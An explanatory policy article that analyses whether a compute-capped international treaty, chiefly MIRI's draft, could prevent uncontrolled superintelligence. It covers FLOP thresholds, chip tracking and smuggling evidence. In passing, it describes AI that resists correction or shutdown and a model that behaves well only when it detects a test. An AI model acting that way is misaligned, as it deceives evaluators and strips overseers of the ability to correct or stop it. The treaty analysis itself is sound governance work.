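# Could a treaty enforced by compute verification prevent uncontrolled superintelligence indefinitely?

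## What is the treaty meant to prevent?

Several research groups have proposed an international treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial intelligence that is far more capable than people and that nobody can control. Under these proposals, governments would cap the computation used to train AI systems, and inspectors would check that they comply. No such treaty exists. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the dialogue that the United States and China are setting up covers testing methods and an alert channel for serious incidents, with no mention of limits on development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a full set of treaty articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that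 AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before somebody builds it.

### The terms

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. American officials now also use "superintelligence", or SI, more loosely to mean AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), for example, is about ordinary AI in military decisions. For their legal text, Scher and colleagues defined superintelligence by its consequences. Their Article II covers any AI whose superhuman thinking would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

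An uncontrolled system is an AI that can defeat human attempts to correct, restrict or shut it down, and that no human authority effectively controls. A superintelligence that obeys a dictator is frightening but doesn't meet this definition, because someone controls it. Nor does a chatbot that slips past its own content filter, because its makers can quickly switch it off. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts the chatbot case as technically a "loss of control", and quotes a policy practitioner who finds that phrase poorly defined. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts such events into three bands. "Deviation" does harm short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control does severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The treaty's main target is the strict kind. The *International AI Safety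 Report 2026* sets a slightly lower threshold, covering cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that wording because it excludes minor cases.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training produces or changes the weights by running the model on huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers. Inference means running the finished model. Both take compute, which means both the calculations and the hardware that does them. Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP it uses. AI chips are processors specialised for this arithmetic, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia.

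Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. A person doing one sum a second would need about 31 million years to match one second of that chip's work. But by their figures, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP), which would take a single H100 about 130 years at its full rated speed. Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once. To compare collections of different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

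According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Much of the treaty's design follows from this gap, because a training run on that scale is hard to hide, while everything needed to use the finished model fits in a small room.

### The weakest-link argument

The case for a treaty that is both worldwide and lasting can start by granting the optimists their best outcome.

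1. Suppose that a government or a company builds superintelligence and keeps it under control. The arrangement stays safe only while no uncontrolled rival of similar power appears.
2. Such a rival could come from any actor with enough chips and skill: another government, another company, in time perhaps a much smaller group. Nobody has to intend harm, since an overconfident builder can lose control as easily as a malicious one can give it away.
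3. Prevention must therefore cover every capable actor, including those that never signed anything.
4. Prevention must also last as long as the danger does, and nothing in the argument so far puts a date on that.

The same reasoning applies equally well before anyone has built superintelligence, which is how Scher and colleagues use it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and no one else did, the next closest actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) uses a similar figure for the American lead, about seven months. These figures measure the distance to today's best models. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far beyond those models superintelligence is, so a partial pause might delay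 it for longer than the figures suggest.

Ordinary law tolerates some failure. A country where 1 per cent of people break the law against murder is in serious trouble, but it can survive. The weakest-link argument allows no such margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty capable actors each have a 99 per cent chance of complying in a given year, independently of one another. The chance that all twenty comply is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of a breach within the year. A breach is only an attempt, and others may stop it in time. But Scher and colleagues base their first article on the assumption that no attempt can be allowed to succeed "even once", and they point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose record they otherwise respect, did not keep India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from getting the bomb.

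Even one success at building a dangerous model would be hard to undo, partly because a model is a file that can be copied. Barnett notes that the weights of the top openly available models come to around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A state that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it, so other states would have to watch every small cluster able to run the model. A model good enough to do AI research could also help produce more capable successors through inference alone, with no large training run for inspectors to notice. Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraining AI and grades each by how reversible it is. All three that involve a dangerous model (developing one, releasing one, releasing an autonomous one) get the worst grade, "almost impossible". The grades are one researcher's judgement, but the point about copying requires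 no speculative assumptions.

### What critics can dispute

It is less clear than the numbered steps suggest that a single uncontrolled rival would be decisive. Article II makes this true by definition, since an AI that could not destroy humanity would not count as superintelligence. The uncertainty is then whether a given violator would build such an AI, which depends partly on who is defending. An AI that could overwhelm people equipped with today's tools might fail against a world that already runs several well-controlled superintelligences on far more hardware. Apollo Research's middle band allows for failures like this, which are terrible but still containable. So the argument is strongest where nobody has superintelligence, and somewhat weaker in the optimists' world it started from. It keeps some force there because the defenders would have to find the rival before they could contain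 it, while working within restrictions that the rival ignores.

A related objection holds that defence can keep pace with new dangerous technologies, as it has with most so far. Scher and colleagues give three replies. First, some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour the attacker permanently. Second, others may favour the defender in the long run but leave people vulnerable at first. For instance, AI that can attack critical computer systems may arrive before anyone has hardened them all. Third, superintelligence may lead to new kinds of technology that nobody has prepared for. They find it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology will prove too dangerous to defend against, but the handful of examples they offer is too little evidence for that much confidence. The second reply is the strongest, because it requires only that defence arrive late.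 But it also gives the least support to a permanent treaty, since a long delay would be enough if defence is only slow.

Experts also disagree about how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Their proposal does not depend on a majority sharing that estimate, since they regard even a 10 per cent risk of extinction as unacceptable. A government that puts the risk at one per cent and expects large economic gains may find it acceptable.

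### Two aims

A treaty could ban all superintelligence, controlled or not. Or it could allow superintelligence only for builders who can show the rest of the world that they have it under control.

Most published proposals would ban superintelligence but allow the ban to be lifted eventually. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter with more than 71,000 signatures, asks for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon as an early backer. Scher and colleagues suggest stricter conditions for lifting their halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) and a single,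 globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Finke notes that a few authors would never lift the ban on certain levels of capability.

The two aims require very different inspections. Under a ban, inspectors look for very large training runs, which are prohibited. Under the permissive aim, they must distinguish a controlled superintelligence from an uncontrolled one, possibly one that behaves well while inspectors are watching. Nobody can do that today. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, judges current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. Some people in the industry doubt that a controlled superintelligence will ever exist. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity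 keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

A ban is easier to check, but it asks governments to give up every benefit of superintelligence for as long as it lasts, which makes cheating or leaving more tempting. Lifting the ban would not remove the need for a regime, and a permanent one may have to follow. Scientific consensus that *someone* can build superintelligence safely doesn't ensure that everyone will, so the weakest-link argument about a careless builder would still apply. Scher and colleagues seem to acknowledge this by including a globally monitored project in their conditions.

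### Why the proposals control compute

AI progress has three main inputs: compute, data and algorithms, the mathematical methods by which models learn. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them, carry them across a border or, in the case of an algorithm, remember them. Compute requires heavy, expensive hardware that uses a lot of power, and the UN board's brief bases its case for compute on five properties of that hardware.

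Compute is *necessary* for training the leading models, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is *detectable*, because large-scale development fills whole data centres. It is *excludable*, because suppliers can withhold chips, unlike ideas already in print. It is *quantifiable*, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. It is also *concentrated*, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Barnett adds that the special memory and the lithography machines behind those chips also come from a handful of suppliers, and that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power.

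Of the five, necessity matters most and is the least secure, because it depends on today's methods and better methods need less compute. The other four are features of an industry, which governments can protect by policy. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not by itself halt AI progress, because data and algorithms would continue to improve. For this reason, the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted combines chip controls with restrictions on research, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes as its two pillars. Restrictions on research lack most of the advantages just listed. A compute cap also limits an input to training without directly measuring danger. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, so they set their limits low.

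### Finding out and making it stop

Verification means finding out whether the parties keep the rules, and enforcement means stopping violations or deterring them. A regime can succeed at one and fail at the other, though discussions of AI treaties often conflate them. If a state expelled the inspectors and started an enormous training run in view of satellites, verification would have worked, since everyone would know about the run, but someone would still have to stop it. Scher and colleagues say explicitly that their methods for catching covert cheating do not prevent open defiance. For that they rely on sanctions and, if those fail, on action to disrupt the project.

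*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two rival countries that also treats monitoring and credible responses as separate requirements for a pause to hold. Detection and response must both happen within a state's breakout time, which is how long it needs to reach the forbidden result once it stops complying. If breakout takes three months and the other governments need six to agree on a response, they will be too late even if they detect the violation instantly. In Gan's model, the time available to respond shrinks as the world's compute grows, because a secret effort can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner.

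Some engineers hope to build chips that both report what they are computing and refuse to run forbidden work. The international proposals rely heavily on such devices, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none is yet reliable enough for governments to depend on. For now, enforcement means governments acting against other governments. A body that could reliably enforce the treaty against any country, indefinitely, would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

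## What limits would the treaty set?

The most detailed draft treaty published so far is the one by Scher and colleagues, who released it in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its main limits come down to four rules, each with a number:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which means any further training of a model after its first long run.
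- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP on a permitted run must report it in advance, get approval and accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

Training below 10²² FLOP needs no permission. Scher and colleagues call the numbers best guesses, which would need further study before anyone signed them.

To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to submit the training code, open the training data to supervised inspection and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. This rule would apply in every member country, so even a laboratory in Brazil would need both approvals. The inspectors would also check that the run used only methods on an approved list. Once the run was under way, the treaty's technical staff (the Coalition Technical Body)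 could demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities. They could also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

The draft also has to define how operations are counted, because computers can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision but more speed. Officials would count either the operations in the format the developer used or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't make a run look smaller by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

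Many existing models exceed the ban's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were over the threshold by the middle of 2025. The *Summary*, a shorter account from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4.

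People could keep using all of these models. Scher and colleagues think a ban on using them would be unworkable because anyone can download the weights of many of them. They rely on the post-training limit to prevent large modifications. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The comparison is loose because the navies gave up ships they already had, whereas AI developers would keep their models and lose only the right to build more at that scale.

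### How long the chips would take

The limits on FLOP and on chips work together, because limiting the number of chips makes large training runs slow. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic has a rated maximum of 989 trillion operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. If 40 per cent of the maximum goes into useful training, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and sixteen chips do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years.

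| Total computation | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (the ban in some looser proposals) | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9½ months |

The larger clusters would do somewhat worse than this in practice, because chips lose more time to communication as their number grows.

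A violator would choose faster settings. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of the rated maximum, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, sixteen chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They call the two-year run "somewhat impractical" for a violator, which is fair, but two years is short for a treaty meant to last indefinitely. The resulting model, though, would be on the scale of models from 2025, which nobody thinks were superintelligent.

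The limit on post-training is easier to evade. At the faster settings, sixteen unmonitored chips could reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days, starting from a model that anyone can download. The largest models might not fit in the chips' memory during training, but smaller ones would.

Someone could also hide many small groups of chips. Sixty-three groups of sixteen make 1,008 chips, enough to reach the banned amount of training in a month if they could all work on one model. To prevent this, the draft treats chips as a single cluster if they sit in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they share a workload. Owners also may not move chips between sites to stay under the limit.

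The right-hand column of the table concerns a different danger, which is that a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the training ban in a working day. The draft would allow such a site as long as its owner declared it and let inspectors in, so the sixteen-chip limit would not prevent this. Prevention would depend on knowing what the chips are doing, almost hour by hour.

The limit is sixteen H100s because a lower one, though safer, would be harder to enforce. In 2025 sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, far more than a hobbyist would spend, and MIRI compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges in its notes that sixteen is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say the number may have to come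 down to eight.

Sixteen H100s also have a total of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster just within the limit could probably run one of the terabyte-sized open models without being monitored.

### Research, and who can change the numbers

The draft would restrict research on general-purpose training methods that greatly raise abilities or cut the computation needed, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, new ways of manufacturing AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which they would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may do, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal. The boundary would be hard to police, because a more efficient way to train a drug-discovery model might work just as well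 on a general one.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. In the earlier version, the Council had fifteen members and mostly decided by majority vote. The head of the technical staff could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to loosen them. It also lets either government block a tightening, which they accept may become necessary as methods improve. If the two governments disagree, the existing threshold would stay in place and become more permissive over time.

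The agreement would have no end date. None of its fifteen articles provides for lifting the ban, so lifting it would take an amendment that every Council member supports. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest when lifting it might be reasonable. Besides the research record and the global project they want to see first, they list an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology. They add that leaders may also want answers on unemployment and the concentration of power. Governments would not have agreed to lift the ban once any of these conditions was met, so they would have to negotiate that later.

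### Other kinds of limit

Governments could choose a different kind of rule altogether, and each kind would give inspectors a different job.

| Kind of limit | What it forbids | What inspectors must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Training above a set number of FLOP | How much computation each run uses |
| Cap on possession and use | Also holding or running a model above the cap | Who has a copy |
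| Tests before deployment | Releasing a model that fails | What a finished model can do |
| Declaration | Large runs that nobody reported | Whether each country's list is complete |
| Permission under verified control | Superintelligence whose builder can't demonstrate control | Whether people could stop it, now and later |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit as MIRI, 10²⁴ FLOP, but applied it to possessing and using models as well as developing them. Taken literally, the treaty would have forced governments to withdraw GPT-4, which was already on sale and exceeded the limit more than tenfold. This broader ban closes the gap that MIRI's draft leaves for old models in law but not in practice, because inspectors can't find every downloaded copy.

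Miotti is also stricter in other ways. His oversight starts at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's figure, and he would ban human-level AI regardless of how much compute its training used. His treaty includes a clause that lets an international agency end the ban once it has compelling evidence that it can build and deploy such systems safely. His definition of FLOP as 32-bit operations is now dated, because it leaves unclear how to count a training run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

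Other proposals set the ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only four named a threshold. MIRI's was the lowest. The two highest, *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025), would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵. So Miotti's figure rose a thousandfold in two years. A cap at 10²⁷ would disrupt the industry far less, and breaking it would take an enormous data centre. But it would also allow models trained with hundreds of times more computation than DeepSeek-V3, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

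A rule that requires tests before deployment would let developers train any model they like but release only those that pass. The advantage of testing the model itself is that size is an unreliable guide to danger, since a large model may be harmless and a small one dangerous. One problem is that testers need a finished model, and by then a thief could steal it, its developers could use it privately, or, if it is the kind of system the treaty exists to prevent, it could already be acting against them.

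Testers also find only what they look for. For that reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rejects tests as the trigger for a pause and instead uses them to adjust a compute cap. If a new model matched the previous best score with less computation, the cap would be lowered. Scher and colleagues propose a similar use for tests. Miotti combines the two approaches below the threshold for his ban, where developers must show safeguards such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities.

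The weakest bargain would only require governments to declare large runs. Scher and colleagues include something like it as the second of six stages in a possible route to their full treaty:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They notify each other before training runs above an agreed size, and once a year they exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems, with the hardware and data centres behind them. They keep weights and algorithms to themselves.
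3. They negotiate the ban and try out inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds it safely.

The paper presents this as a hypothetical scenario and does not recommend it. A declaration rule places little burden on each side and gives the other some warning, but it doesn't prevent any run. A government could announce a run intended to produce superintelligence, start it the next morning and still comply. The rule is worth having if it leads to the third stage, but is otherwise a poor substitute for the treaty.

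### What permission under control would have to specify

A rule that allowed superintelligence under verified control would need far more detail than a number. Negotiators would have to settle at least these points:

- Which system has permission. A licence would have to cover one exact set of weights on identified hardware, because further training can change how a model behaves.
- What control means in practice. Named people must be able to correct, restrict and shut down the system, including when a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.
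- What counts as proof, and who judges it. Rival governments have to believe the evidence as well as the builder, and they need some way to allow for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.
- How the builder protects the weights. A stolen copy has all the abilities of the original and none of the safeguards around it.
- What the system may work on. A controlled superintelligence could design an uncontrolled successor if its owners told it to, or if they failed to notice.
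- When permission ends, and who can end it. A change to the model, a security breach or a coup could each make last year's proof worthless.

Miotti's lifting clause comes closest to a rule of this kind, and it leaves "compelling evidence" undefined.

Governments can't define any of these conditions in terms of FLOP. Suppose two developers each use 10²⁷ FLOP, and one builds a system that its operators can switch off while the other builds one that stops them from doing so. Any FLOP limit would permit both runs or forbid both. The FLOP count also stays the same when a thief copies the weights or an operator removes a safeguard. At most, a FLOP limit could determine which developers have to apply for permission.

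### Is FLOP a good measure of danger?

Critics say that FLOP is a poor guide to danger even under a simple ban. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), FLOP is appealing partly because a model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computation in training. But fewer errors on training data don't predictably make a model more dangerous. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail.

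Developers can get more ability out of little training in several ways. One is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Another is fine-tuning, a light form of post-training that usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. For a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 10²² FLOP, so much of this work would need no approval under MIRI's draft.

A developer can also use more compute for inference, by letting a model reason for longer or by having it try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more inference. If reductions that large are possible, a model trained right at MIRI's limit could match one trained with a hundred times as much compute. The same paper reviews existing rules based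 on training compute and finds that none places any obligation on inference.

Scher and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, whereas anyone can estimate the FLOP. They also point out that a number leaves less room for argument than a description. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which was easier to apply than a ban on "large" explosions would have been. Because FLOP is a weak measure of ability, Scher and colleagues also set the cap low, restrict research and have the technical staff test permitted models, so that the thresholds can be lowered if smaller runs start producing stronger results.

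The strength of this reply depends on whether you worry more about banning harmless models or allowing dangerous ones. A cap on FLOP will certainly forbid some harmless models, and its proposers accept the loss of their benefits. For safety, FLOP doesn't have to track danger closely, as long as no run below the cap produces a dangerous model. A low cap makes such a model less likely, and for new models no critic has offered governments a better measure to use before a run begins.

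The reply is weaker for models that already exist, because a cap on training does not restrict them and the draft lets their owners run them on any number of chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence through inference alone. Developers have released much stronger models in the year since. Scher and colleagues concede that once a model can do a substantial part of AI development itself, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive inspections than their draft provides.

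## Can the world's AI chips be found and followed?

A cap on training does little good if a government can hide a building full of chips from other governments. The regime would need a list of the world's AI chips, with a location for each, and a way to notice when some go missing. Companies already keep most of the records needed to add future chips to the list. The millions already in use are harder to trace because many have changed hands since they left the factory.

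### From the factory to the scrapheap

Making an advanced AI chip requires a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance by specialists, so a record of its location could begin at delivery and be updated at every service visit. American lawmakers hope to exploit chipmakers' dependence on toolmakers. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a bill known as the Match Act would limit the chipmaking tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. The two companies would also need US permission to service restricted machines already in China.

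The next step is fabrication, where TSMC dominates. The company knows how many wafers it starts for each customer and how many working chips each wafer yields, and inspectors would need both figures. They would also have to see the rejects destroyed, or they would be trusting the factory's count of working chips. Governments already ask factories for some of this information. Under a US rule from November 2026, suppliers need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the Commerce Department has approved or authorised the chips' designer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

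AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Inspectors could use memory sales as a second way to count AI chips. An H100 uses five stacks, so if the memory makers report selling five million stacks for H100s, there should be about a million H100s. A large mismatch would mean some of the reported figures were wrong.

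Packaging joins the processor to its memory. TSMC does much of this work too, alongside contractors such as ASE and Amkor. The chip is now a finished product, so this is a natural point to give it a serial number and a secret cryptographic key for identifying it later.

Then the manufacturer sells it. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, credits Nvidia with 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of the total for the five makers it covers. Google follows with 976,000, AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own data centres, so there are fewer transfers to trace. Nvidia's chips usually pass through a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro or Lenovo, and often through a distributor as well. The November rule requires monthly reports on shipments to American-owned companies in five countries,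 including Malaysia and Singapore. Each report must list the product, quantity, date, destination and parties to the sale. A treaty register would need the same details for every country, including the United States.

Once the chips are in a data centre, inspectors can count them and put up cameras to make sure none leave. Chips are easiest to lose track of when they are resold, because the manufacturer may never hear of the sale. Scrapped chips also need to be tracked, since someone can repair a broken chip. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

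China is the biggest gap in this chain. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that has to make chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its collection of studies *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could be around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

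Those figures may reassure an American official worried about losing a race, but they should reassure a treaty inspector much less. Even at its late-2025 rate, Huawei was shipping more than half a million H100-equivalents a year, and the companies that made and sold them answer to one government. Unless China let inspectors into its factories, outsiders would have to trust its account of how many chips were made. Tighter export bans may make this worse by giving Chinese companies more reason to build a complete supply chain at home, which would leave inspectors without foreign suppliers' records to check against China's figures.

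### The chips already sold

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. The stock has roughly tripled each year since 2022, so if that pace has held, it is now above 60 million.

A 1 per cent error in a count of 20 million could leave 200,000 H100-equivalents uncounted. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in three and a half hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in under five months. In a count of 60 million, the same error could miss 600,000.

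A lower cap on compute prohibits more of the dangerous models, but enforcing it requires a far more complete list of chips. Someone with a year needs only about 80 hidden chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or one in every 250,000 of the 2025 stock. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time takes about 80,000 chips, or 0.4 per cent of that stock. Missing 80 chips would matter little at present, but it would matter much more if better methods made runs of 10²⁴ FLOP dangerous.

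Public estimates are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90 per cent ranges span about a factor of two. It leaves out smaller manufacturers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, which is sensible for studying an industry but inadequate for an inventory. Manufacturers' sales records would be far more exact, though they show who first bought a chip and not where it is now.

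Most AI chips belong to very few owners, which makes them easier to find. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Customs records and estimates of domestic production suggest that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent. Inspectors could probably account for most of the stock by visiting a few dozen companies, but the last few per cent would take most of the effort.

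Scher and colleagues divide the task of locating AI chips into two problems. Each government must find the clusters in its own territory, including any that small companies or individuals haven't disclosed. It must then convince rivals that it isn't hiding clusters of its own. Police powers can help a government find clusters, but rivals need a way to check its claims that works even if the police are helping to deceive them.

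Their timetable begins with the largest sites, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day and mostly stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would keep ownership of their chips but move them into shared, secure buildings, perhaps in return for cheap electricity. International inspectors would accompany every large transfer. The table lists the deadlines and Scher and colleagues' ratings of how useful some of the methods are when one country checks another.

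| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline | Satellites | Power monitoring | Inspections | Sales records | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | High | High | High | High | High |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Some | None | High | High | High |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | None | None | High | High | High |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | None | None | Some | High | High |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the bottom row looks optimistic. Two or three people can run sixteen chips, so there may be nobody to report them. The first-day deadline also depends on governments having spent the months before the treaty finding the big sites and preparing to monitor them. Otherwise, a state would have time to move chips before anyone counted them.

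### Evidence from smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the results give some evidence of how well a government can follow chips that people want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of these controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

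The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were missing or on their way to China. It scales this figure up to include undetected cases, assuming that around a quarter of the trade is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. That fraction is partly based on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second calculation starts from the black market inside China. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The central results are 530,000 and 700,000. Their closeness gives the estimate some support, though the two calculations draw on some of the same cases and news reports.

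Earlier work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The US government hasn't published a comparable total, but officials don't dispute that smuggling occurs. "It's happening," the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told lawmakers, according to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*.

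In the largest criminal case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive insists that his company "counted every one", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. After more than a year of investigation, there is still no public explanation, accepted by both sides, for the difference of about 50,000 processors.

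Site visits can fail too. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Allen cited reports that smugglers had fooled inspectors by passing off other servers as the ones they had shipped away. Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal what a visit misses. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade statistics alone can't prove what the shipments contained.

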